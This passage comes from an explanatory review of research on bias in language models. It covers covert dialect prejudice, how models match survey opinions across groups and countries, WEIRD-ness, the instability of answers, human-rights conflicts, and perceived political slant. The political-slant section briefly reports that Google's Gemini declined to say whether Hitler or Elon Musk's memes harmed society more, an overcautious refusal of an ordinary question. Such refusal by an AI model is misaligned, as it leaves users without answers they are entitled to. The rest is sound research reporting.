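A second study casts doubt on hiring Black annotators as a remedy. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, five of them in African American English, and then to answer questions about their beliefs. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the five posts. With only about 80 Black participants, the study could have missed a small difference. It also did not select participants who speak the dialect, and race is an imperfect guide to who does.

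People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the dialect posts racist, with a correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The relationship was much stronger for posts that were prejudiced against Black people, in which people with higher scores saw much less racism (a correlation of −0.57). In a follow-up with 571 posts, conservative annotators rated African American English as more offensive, but those posts could also contain swearing, which conservatives in the first experiment disliked in any dialect.

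In what they describe as a pilot analysis, Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings of different annotators, including "language purists", who believe there is one correct way to use English. For posts in African American English, the scores correlated more strongly with the purists' ratings than with other annotators' ratings. If this result holds up, a company that installs the detector also adopts a view of correct English, probably without knowing it.

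### Same content, two varieties

Comparing tweets from different writers doesn't show whether the judges are reacting to the dialect or to what the writers said. Sociolinguists separate the two with the matched-guise technique, which dates from around 1960. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects, often by the same speaker, and rate the speaker's character. If the content and the voice are the same, any difference in the ratings comes from the language or dialect.

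Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique to language models:

1. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".
2. They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be". No prompt mentioned race.
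3. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each of a list of adjectives as the next word.
4. They compared the probabilities for the two versions and averaged over all the pairs.

For an adjective x and n pairs of texts, the comparison is

association = (1/n) Σ log [ P(x | African American version) / P(x | standard version) ]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average across pairs means the model associates the adjective more with African American English. The researchers also ran the test on unpaired tweets, because real applicants or defendants rarely say the same thing, and the results were similar overall.

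The twelve models, of which GPT-4 was the newest, associated African American English with adjectives such as "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against nonstandard writing does not explain it.

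The same models were much more favorable when asked directly about African Americans. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists GPT-4's strongest associations with African Americans as "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". GPT-4's strongest associations with people who write in the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

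Preference training seems to have improved only the answers about race. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favorability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which did. For speakers of the dialect, it stayed near −1. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that preference training data contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Annotators can reject a racist sentence, but they can't see that a model would have judged the same applicant differently if the applicant had used another dialect.

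The paper's most quoted claim is that the models' stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have ever recorded in people. The human baseline comes from a series of studies, the first from 1933, in which Americans picked from a list the adjectives they thought best described African Americans. Those participants answered a question about a named group, while the models responded to text in a dialect. Nobody gave people the same tweets and prompts, so the comparison shows that the models' associations are harsh, but it doesn't establish that they are harsher than those of people today. The paper does cite an experiment on how people react to the dialect, in which listeners judged a Black man giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when he used African American English.

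No human baseline is needed to judge the results on convictions and sentences, because they compare the model's own decisions across two dialects. The charge of bias depends on the principle that a court or an employer should treat the same statement the same way in either dialect. Finding an equally large gap among jurors would not make the model's gap acceptable.

### Two tweets side by side

An employer who uses a model to screen applicants will often ask it to compare them. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, therefore gave three models the same 2,019 pairs in two ways. The models rated each tweet either alone or next to its counterpart, from 1 to 5, on twelve traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The researchers measured the gap for each trait as

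d = mean difference between the paired scores / standard deviation of the differences

By convention, a d of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. When the models rated tweets one at a time, they favored the standard versions. The gap generally grew when they rated tweets side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the average d rose by about half, and the number of traits with at least a medium effect went from eight to eleven. In the side-by-side condition, labeling each tweet's dialect widened the gap further for both DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model.

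Kondapally and colleagues say that this last result contradicts the earlier finding that models are less prejudiced when race is explicit. But the two studies made different things explicit, and a model may have learned to speak well of African Americans as a group and still rate a text lower when a label confirms that it is nonstandard. The study also has no human comparison, and people who see two versions of a sentence side by side may exaggerate the difference too, especially if the form asks how "sophisticated" each one is.

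The researchers tried to close the gap by training Llama 3.1 to give both versions of each tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. This reduced the gap for some traits and widened it for others. They also had to choose a reference. If a model rates the standard tweet 4 for intelligence and the other 3, scoring both 4, both 3, or both 3.5 would treat them equally. The researchers chose the standard tweet's score because it was less affected by negative stereotypes, and acknowledged that this makes one dialect the reference point.

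### Speakers rate the replies

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested how ChatGPT replies to ten varieties of English, including Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Nigerian and Singaporean English. They first gave GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each variety and counted ten distinctive features in the messages and the replies. The replies kept 78% of the Standard American features and 72% of the Standard British ones, but only 16% of the Indian, 13% of the Nigerian and 2% of the Jamaican features.

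These figures don't show that anything is wrong, because a Jamaican may not want a chatbot to reply in Jamaican English, just as she may not want a bank clerk in London to. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recruited native speakers of each variety to rate the replies to it. Replies to the other eight varieties were rated 19% worse than replies to the two standard ones for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension.

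When told to match the writer's style, GPT-3.5 showed less understanding and more stereotyping than in its ordinary replies. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and showed more understanding than GPT-3.5's, but they also showed 18% more stereotyping.

Each group rated replies only to its own variety, so part of the gap could come from stricter raters. The messages also differed in kind, with the American and British ones taken from Reddit, the Singaporean ones from text messages, and those from Nigeria, India, Jamaica, Kenya and Ireland from personal letters. A chatbot's answer to a stranger's family letter may sound condescending in any dialect. Still, speakers are the best judges of whether a reply insults them, and a panel of Americans could easily have missed what those speakers objected to.

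### A prejudice the public shares

Most of these studies have no human participants who did the same task as the model. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) includes them. Straattaal ("street language") is a way of speaking Dutch that arose among young people from migrant families in the cities of the western Netherlands. It mixes in words from Sranan (a language of Suriname), Papiamento, Moroccan languages and English. For example, *doekoe* means money.

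In one task, 83 Dutch people and seven models rated Straattaal and Standard Dutch on 0-to-100 scales, such as one from "without migration background" to "with migration background". The difference between the two ratings measures the association. In a second task, 40 other people and the same models assigned words from both varieties to one of two names, such as Mohamed and Thomas. A score of 1 means every Straattaal word went to the name associated with migrants and every standard word to the other, and 0 means no pattern.

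| | Words assigned to names | Straattaal rated more migrant (points) | Straattaal rated lower class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch participants | 0.84 | 45 | 36 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 50 | 46 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41 | 43 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 | −18 | −10 |

Claude and GPT-5.1 come close to the Dutch participants on the first two measures. The comparison is approximate because the models sorted many more words than the participants did, and the models' figures are averages over prompts that told them to answer as a Straattaal speaker, a non-speaker or neither.

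It is defensible either to call a model that shares the public's prejudice skewed or to say it isn't. If these participants are the reference, GPT-5.1 is not skewed, because it differs from them by only about four points for migration background. A sociolinguist who wants a model to predict how Dutch people will react to a word would count that as a success, and would call Qwen skewed because it shows almost no association between the words and the names.

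The second answer is yes, because the public is the wrong reference. If a Dutch employer uses the model to read job applications, some applicants will be Straattaal speakers. Participants who called themselves speakers rated the variety about 21 points more favorably, relative to Standard Dutch, than non-speakers did. A model that matches the whole sample is therefore skewed relative to the speakers. An employer could also reject both references and insist that a word for money should not affect an application at all.

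The word "prejudice" here covers both associating Straattaal with migrants and judging whether it is good or bad. Speakers and non-speakers did not differ significantly in how strongly they made the association, which partly reflects where the variety came from, but they disagreed in their judgments. A model that links a word to the people who use it has learned something true about Dutch society, but if it also rates an applicant lower for using the word, it adopts one group's judgment over the other's.

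Straattaal speakers were hard to identify. The researchers asked participants twice whether they used Straattaal, and 21 of the 83 gave inconsistent answers, which left only 20 consistent speakers. Simulated speakers are a poor substitute. When the researchers told models to answer as speakers, the models rated Straattaal above Standard Dutch. The difference between models playing speakers and models playing non-speakers was 68 points, more than three times the difference between the real groups, so a developer who consulted simulated speakers would greatly overestimate how much the two groups disagree.

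### Who says it sounds natural

Outside English, developers often face the more basic question of whether the model's output sounds like the language at all. Native speakers seem the obvious judges, though it is hard to define who counts as one. In *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About*, Nissim (2026) describes how native speakers lost that role in Italy. In 2020 the makers of GePpeTto, the first generative model trained only on Italian, asked Italians how natural its sentences sounded. The texts were sometimes awkward but recognizably Italian.

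Several later models started from Meta's Llama family instead. Italian made up about 0.11% of Llama 2's training text. Italian researchers adapted the models by training them on instructions and answers machine-translated from English. In one example, someone orders a Bloody Mary at a bar at 7:30 in the morning, and another depends on an anagram that works only in English. The researchers then tested most of these models automatically, largely on translated exams. A model can do well on such exams while writing Italian that no Italian would write, because the exams and the training data both come from English. Nissim argues that developers should first decide what kind of language they want a model to produce, and that the answer may differ between a commercial product and a tool for studying Italian.

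Some developers now use one model to judge how natural another sounds. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 3 rewrite machine-translated prompts in twelve languages to sound more natural. For German, it could replace "Thanksgiving" with "Erntedankfest", the German harvest festival, and the answer then listed German dishes. They compared a smaller model trained on the rewritten prompts and Gemma's answers with one trained on plain translations. GPT-4.1 preferred the first model's creative writing 63.8% of the time. Human raters confirmed the general improvement in a subset of the languages.

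The method probably removes some real mistakes, but an automated judge can only predict what a native speaker would accept. The researchers also measured naturalness by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a model. They calculated it with another version of Gemma 3, so a low score may mean only that the text resembles Gemma's own writing. Prompts that Gemma had made longer and harder scored lowest, and the researchers found those prompts repetitive. Automated judges are likely to be least reliable in languages with little text online, and developers also have the fewest speakers of those languages available to check the results.

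Even a panel of real speakers may represent the wrong variety. *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2025) compares Naija, a pidgin with about 120 million speakers in Nigeria, with West African Pidgin English, which the BBC uses for news across the region. The two differ in vocabulary and word order. The AI systems tested based their output only on the BBC's variety, so a developer who had BBC readers check that output could conclude that it sounded natural even if most Naija speakers found it foreign.

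### The standard variety as default

Developers could avoid many of these choices by having chatbots write in the standard language unless a user asks for something else. The main argument for this is that most readers would understand it. People in Kingston, Nairobi and Glasgow speak differently, but most who can read English learned to read it from something close to a standard variety. Many users also want the standard language because they need a cover letter or an essay that someone else will judge by its rules. And speakers' ratings of ChatGPT's imitations suggest that a clumsy attempt at someone's dialect can be worse than none.

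Sociolinguists reply that this treats the standard as neutral when it is a product of social power. They use the term "standard-language ideology" for the belief that one variety is correct and the others are defective versions of it. Fleisig and colleagues quote the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green, who describes a standard language as "abstracted, idealized" and "imposed from above". In their view, no real community speaks it. English also has more than one standard, and GPT-3.5 often defaulted to the American one. When people wrote to it in British English, the share of texts with British spelling was about 40 percentage points lower in the replies than in the messages.

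The ideology also affects the evidence for the default. Oldenhof and colleagues cite Gururangan and colleagues, who showed that the filters developers use to select "high-quality" training text disproportionately discard nonstandard writing. A model then handles dialects badly partly because its developers filtered out text written in them, and its poor performance becomes a reason to keep the standard as the default. User preferences are similarly flawed as evidence, since speakers can absorb society's low opinion of their own dialect. Someone who has heard since school that her English is broken may ask for the standard because she believes this or because she knows employers believe it.

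She still wants the cover letter in standard English, whatever her reasons, and a chatbot that refused to write it would only make her job search harder. The practical case for the standard is strong, but it applies only to what the chatbot writes. It doesn't justify flagging a harmless post, misreading a question in Jamaican English, or rating an applicant as less intelligent for making the same statement in another dialect. A developer can choose a standard variety for the replies and still rely on speakers of each dialect to judge whether the model understands them and treats them with respect.

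## Whose survey answers a model should match

Judgments about dialect often come from small panels that may not represent anyone else. Opinion surveys use much larger samples, which pollsters select or weight to represent a whole public. Researchers can put the same questions to a language model and measure how far its answers are from those of Russians, Americans or Americans over 65. They still have to decide which of these groups the model should resemble, if any.

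### From a survey question to a score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 1,498 questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, into a test called OpinionQA. The procedure for each question has four steps:

1. The researchers show the model the question and its answer options, labeled A, B, C and so on.
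2. They record the probability that the model gives to each letter as the next word.
3. They set aside the option of refusing to answer and rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. They measure the distance between these probabilities and the shares of a group's respondents who chose each option.

Answer options often form a scale, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore chose the Wasserstein distance, which counts both how much probability has to move to turn one set of answers into the other and how many steps along the scale it has to go. For N options in order, it is

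W = Σ |F_model(k) − F_group(k)|, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

where F(k) is the share of answers that fall on the first k options. The score for a question is

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and a model's score for a group is the average over all questions. A score of 1 means identical answers. Suppose everyone in a group picks the first of four options. A model that always picks the second option scores 0.67, and a model that always picks the fourth scores 0. The Jensen-Shannon distance, which Chooi used to compare word pairs, would put both models equally far from the group because it ignores the order of the options.

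The formula also limits how well a model can match groups that disagree. If two groups are a distance d apart, the model's distances to them must add up to at least d. On a four-option question where the groups are one step apart, the model's average score across them can't exceed 0.83.

### Sixty American groups

Santurkar and colleagues compared the survey answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of US adults as a whole and of 60 groups within the country. Each of the 60 groups answered more like the overall public than any model did. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change.

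Scores for two OpenAI models show that the groups whose survey answers they matched best changed between davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, a later model with preference training.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
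| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |

The base model matched poorer Americans better than richer ones, and the later model did the reverse. The later model was further than the base model from all four groups, but it moved away from liberals and high earners less than from the other two. Its shift "toward" them was only relative, much like Llama 2's shift "toward" Nigerian English. OpenAI also changed more than the preference training between the two models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

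Much of the lost score comes from overconfidence. On most questions text-davinci-003 assigned more than 99% probability to a single option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. If a group splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores only 0.6. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also compared the model with each group's most common answers on contentious topics. It came close to those of liberals and moderates, but understated the disagreement within both groups.

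Whether a model should reproduce the spread of opinion depends on how the model is used. A pollster who wants to simulate a survey needs the 60-to-40 split. A chatbot that reproduced it would answer the same question one way for 60% of users and the opposite way for the other 40%.

All the models matched some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. OpenAI reported almost no annotators over 65 for an earlier model, which may explain part of this. But Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI has not published who rated its commercial models. Telling a model to answer as a member of a given group usually improved the match a little, but the gaps between groups remained.

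The researchers offer OpinionQA as a probe and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". A model with a perfect score would reproduce the public's prejudices along with its other opinions.

### From one country to many

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries. Their test, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, which studies beliefs in many countries. They gave the test to a chat model from Anthropic, their employer, and scored the model's similarity to each country's average answers as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. The model was most similar to the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America.

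The model's answers were most similar to those of Americans, but still not very similar. As an example, the table gives the share choosing a strong economy over a good democracy when asked which matters more.

| | Chose "a strong economy" | Skew of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model | 1.35% | |
| United States | 41.2% | −40 points |
| Turkey | 48.67% | −47 points |
| Russia | 83.08% | −82 points |

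A developer who raised the model's figure to 41% would remove the skew relative to Americans but leave a 42-point skew relative to Russians. A developer who wanted to match "the world" would have to decide how to weight countries. The three countries average 58% if weighted equally and about 53% if weighted by population. Equal weighting would give Andorra, which takes part in the World Values Survey and has fewer than 100,000 people, as much influence as the United States.

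A developer could instead let the model adapt to each user's country. Durmus and colleagues tried this by asking how someone from a named country would answer. The model's answers moved closer to that country's overall, but sometimes overshot. By default, the model called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 0.8% of the time, compared with about 31% of both Americans and Russians. When asked to answer as a Russian, it called such sex unacceptable 73.9% of the time, moving from about 30 points below the Russian figure to about 43 points above it. It called such sex acceptable only 0.5% of the time, although 42.1% of Russians do. Asking the questions in Russian did not help, as the model's answers stayed closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

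Durmus and colleagues do not say how much each country's views should count, and they acknowledge that national averages hide disagreement within countries.

### The humans that GPT resembles

Developers often describe a model's results as "human-level" or "human-like". In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked which humans these claims refer to. They used the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, in which 94,278 people in 65 nations answered questions between 2017 and 2022, mostly in face-to-face interviews. They put the questions to OpenAI's GPT, collected 1,000 answers to each, and analyzed 262 of the questions.

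For each nation, they correlated people's average answers with GPT's across all the items. A high correlation means that GPT's answers tended to be high and low on the same items as that nation's. They then compared these correlations with each nation's cultural distance from the United States, a measure available for 49 nations. The correlation between the two was −.70, so GPT resembled people less the more their culture differed from that of the United States. Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance (0.70² = 0.49).

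In a separate analysis that grouped the nations by their answers, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay and furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. But on some dimensions it resembled no nation in the survey. GPT's answers are therefore closest to those of WEIRD societies, but don't always match them.

Atari and colleagues also gave GPT two tests that were not about opinions. In the first, GPT had to pick the two that belong together from three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard. Pairing hair with beard groups them by category, which WEIRD people tend to prefer, while pairing hair with shampoo groups them by use. GPT's pattern of answers was closest to that of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the second, they asked GPT for ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". GPT's answers were mostly personal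 traits, like those of WEIRD people, who are a minority of the world's population. People elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles.

### Wealth, democracy and the limits of "WEIRD"

Calling a model WEIRD does not specify which of the label's five traits matter. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 Instruct with 64 countries and territories on 47 questions about social values, and estimated how well each trait predicted the distance between the model and a country, holding the other four constant. Only national income per person (coefficient −0.47) and being Western (−0.32) had significant effects, with negative coefficients meaning a closer match. The model also matched Russia and the major East Asian societies fairly well.

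Qi and colleagues conclude that researchers should pay more attention to poorer populations. The ranking of the two factors is less certain than this suggests, because the p-values imply a standard error of about 0.16 for each coefficient. Atari and colleagues' results support the role of wealth, with a correlation of 0.85 between GPT's resemblance to a nation and that nation's economic output per person. But *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports a different result using the same wave of the World Values Survey. Zhou and colleagues ranked countries by their similarity to each of five models and compared this ranking with rankings by each letter of WEIRD. For GPT-3.5, the rank correlation was 0.42 for democracy, 0.28 for being Western and 0.17 for income. Democracy also came first for the other four models. Both results can be correct, because Zhou and colleagues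 looked at each letter separately and used the whole survey, whereas Qi and colleagues held the other letters constant and used one block of questions.

Joseph Henrich, who helped coin the term "WEIRD", warns against this kind of analysis. His entry on the term in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the acronym as a device for making researchers aware of their narrow samples, and says its letters weren't based on a theory. He also objects to "non-WEIRD" as a category, comparing it to discovering penguins and then classing the rest of nature as "non-penguins", which would group cobras with robins even though they have little else in common.

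He recommends measuring the cultural distance between populations, as Atari and colleagues did. This avoids the two-way split, but measuring only the distance from the United States still puts every society on a single scale, and two countries equally far from the United States can be very far from each other.

Ghai (2021), in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, argues that the world's people don't divide neatly into two groups and that the label "non-WEIRD" oversimplifies their lives. A commentary from the Association for Psychological Science adds that comparisons between WEIRD and non-WEIRD samples neglect differences within countries. For example, more Russian respondents called sex outside marriage acceptable than unacceptable, so a model that learned "Russians are conservative" would misrepresent the larger of these two groups.

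Even the claim that models fit Americans best can depend on how one measures fit. *Beyond WEIRD* (2025) compared real respondents in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates with respondents simulated by GPT-4. Real and simulated answers tended to correlate less strongly in the two Gulf states. The simulated people were more progressive and more financially literate than the real ones in all three countries, but the gap was smaller in the Gulf states. GPT-4 was therefore better at predicting which answers would be high or low among Americans, but in some respects it overstated those answers by more.

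### Answers that change with the format

All these comparisons assume that a model's answers are fairly stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this assumption on five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the format, reversing the order of the options in some versions and asking for the text of the answer instead of its number in others. The effect of changing the format was often larger than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

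Khan and colleagues also revisited a finding by Mazeika and colleagues, who had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries. GPT-4o appeared to value American lives less than Chinese ones, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. The model again favored some countries over others when Khan and colleagues removed the neutral option, "no preference", from their own scale, but it chose that option for every pair when they included it.

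They conclude that the original result depends on the forced choice. That doesn't show that GPT-4o treats all countries equally. Developers train chatbots to avoid such comparisons, and a model that answers neutrally when asked directly can still show a tendency elsewhere, as Hofmann and colleagues found with dialect.

The instability is a bigger problem for small differences than for broad patterns. Random shifts in a model's answers would normally weaken a correlation across 49 nations, so they are unlikely to have produced the −.70. A systematic bias, such as favoring the first option, is more worrying because it could bring the model closer to countries whose people happen to answer that way. Santurkar and colleagues' results held when they repeated their tests with other prompts and with the options shuffled. The robustness checks Atari and colleagues report for their main correlation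 change the statistics but not the wording.

People also react to the order and format of survey questions. Khan and colleagues gave the altered versions only to models, so their study doesn't show whether models react more than people do.

They provide stronger evidence against using models as substitutes for a public. When they told models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Optimizing the prompts on real answers reduced this to 1.9 times. A researcher who lacks data on Nigerian opinion would, on average, do better to use another country's survey than to ask one of these models to play a Nigerian. Developers have since replaced the models in all these studies, so the figures may not hold for current chatbots.

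### Matching the world and respecting human rights

The World Values Survey asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. GPT-3.5 answered "never justified", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of respondents in Tajikistan. Relative to Tajikistan, the model is heavily skewed toward condemning the violence. Few people would call that a bias, and a developer who removed it to represent the world better would make the model worse.

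Zhou and colleagues tested whether this conflict is general. They asked five models the survey's questions, then had three models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) judge whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An answer counted as a violation if at least two judges flagged it. The researchers repeated the test with Asian, Arab and African charters because critics might regard the Universal Declaration as Western. The table gives the results for the Universal Declaration and for the human rights declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

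| Model | Rank correlation with "Western" | Rank correlation with "Democratic" | Violations, Universal Declaration | Violations, ASEAN declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violate human rights. BLOOM, for example, agreed that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man" and that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. The researchers see a trade-off, because a model that represents more cultures is also more likely to repeat discriminatory beliefs.

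The figures support this only weakly. The gap of 2 to 4 percentage points appears only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, which Zhou and colleagues consider the most WEIRD of the five models, had almost the same rate as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and the highest rate under the ASEAN declaration. The percentages are consistent with about 350 answers per model, so even the widest gap under the Universal Declaration, between BLOOM and GPT-4, is only about 13 answers.

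The models also differ in ways other than culture. BLOOM's developers trained it on 46 languages, but its original version is a base model, which has had no preference training. If Zhou and colleagues used that version, its agreement with sexist statements may reflect this lack of training more than its exposure to other cultures. A low correlation with the WEIRD measures doesn't prove that a model represents the world well, since a model equally unlike every country could also have one.

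The judging adds further uncertainty. The researchers checked 150 answers by hand and found the judges right 91% of the time. But if only about 14% of answers are violations, a judge that never reported one would be right 86% of the time. Some of the violations the judges counted are doubtful. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. The answer may be false, depending on the country, but saying that abuses happen is different from approving of them.

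The answers from Tajikistan are enough to show that matching a public's views can mean endorsing something that violates human rights law. A model can avoid this by separating description from advice. The 23% figure is correct when a researcher asks how people in Tajikistan answered, but irrelevant when a user asks whether he may hit his wife.

Zhou and colleagues suggest Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles, as a partial remedy. The Anthropic model in Durmus and colleagues' study had already been trained this way. Some of its principles were based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and others encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. Its answers still most closely matched those of people in the United States and similar countries, so the principles did not make its opinions representative of the world, though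 such principles may keep a model from endorsing abuse.

### Training a model to match a public

If a developer chose a public to match, surveys could cover only a small share of the questions users ask, so the model would have to apply what it learned to new questions. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested whether this happens by training Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model, to reproduce the spread of American answers in OpinionQA. This is a form of pluralistic alignment, which aims to make models reflect disagreement among people.

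Jo trained the model on 70% of the questions and used the rest to choose the best version and test it. The average Wasserstein distance from the public fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 on the test questions, which the model had not seen, almost as low as the 0.12 on the training questions.

Part of that gain may have come from making the model less certain. Jo also adjusted the original model's temperature, which can spread its probability more evenly over the options without changing their order. A single temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17, achieving more than half of the improvement from training. The rest required the model to learn more about what Americans think.

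In another experiment, Jo trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. The match improved for all but one combination of topics. It improved most where opinions are likely to be related, such as when the model was trained on politics and tested on trust in institutions. All the questions came from surveys of Americans, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on one country's answers would come closer to another's.

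As a side effect, the training made the model worse on almost every topic in a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo also trained a version on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people respond to prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read". That version improved on the knowledge test, but it stopped about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines.

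The survey-trained model's multiple-choice answers moved much closer to those of the American public, but its writing showed no such change. Jo asked it open questions, including what it thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and found no discernible difference from the original model's replies.

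## Political slant as judged by Americans, Swiss voters and a written standard

Jo's experiment suggests that a model's answers to survey questions can be a poor guide to what it writes. To measure slant in the writing, someone has to place each text between left and right and decide what counts as neutral. Researchers have set that neutral point by asking American readers, comparing models with politicians and referendum results, writing down what a fair answer looks like, and having the model argue both sides. The same model can come out left-leaning by one of these methods and centrist by another.

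### American readers

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, of Dartmouth and Stanford, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), participants compared the answers in pairs and made 180,126 evaluations. A model's slant is the average of these judgments, so an answer counts as neutral when American readers, on average, see no lean in it.

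Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Readers perceived a slant four times as strong in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated the least slanted.

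When Republicans and Democrats agree on the direction of a model's slant, the panel's overall rating of that direction depends less on who is on the panel. Suppose negative numbers mean left, and Republicans rate a model −0.4 while Democrats rate it −0.1. A panel with equal numbers of each gives −0.25, and a panel with three Democrats for every Republican gives about −0.18. Changing the mix changes the size of the slant, but no mix of these two groups can bring it to zero. The agreement was limited, however, in a rerun that Hall describes in the essay *AI's Political Architecture*. It used models released by late summer 2025, and Democrats saw a left slant in only three of five major models.

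Readers in other countries might place the same answers differently on the political spectrum. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that the United States should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance, and American readers rated this answer left-leaning. Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades. Every member of the European Union has abolished it, so a reader there might see the answer as a statement of the status quo. Few such ratings exist from people outside the United States.

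The researchers don't treat perceived slant as proof of bias. Hall told Harrison that readers may see a correct answer as slanted and an incorrect one as neutral. The study mostly used questions on which people disagree about values, and the team plans to test others on which the facts are clear. In his essay, Hall recalls that in February 2024 Google's Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more. Some readers might see that bad answer as neutral.

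Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, readers perceived less slant and trusted the answers more. So a developer could use such ratings as a target, though Hall notes that neutral answers may favor the status quo.

### The same questions under different instructions

*The Washington Post* reused the questions in June 2026 but had a reporter judge the answers (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Models had to answer in no more than 30 words, and the reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. By this measure, a neutral answer mentions both sides. GPT-5.5, which powers ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its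 answers.

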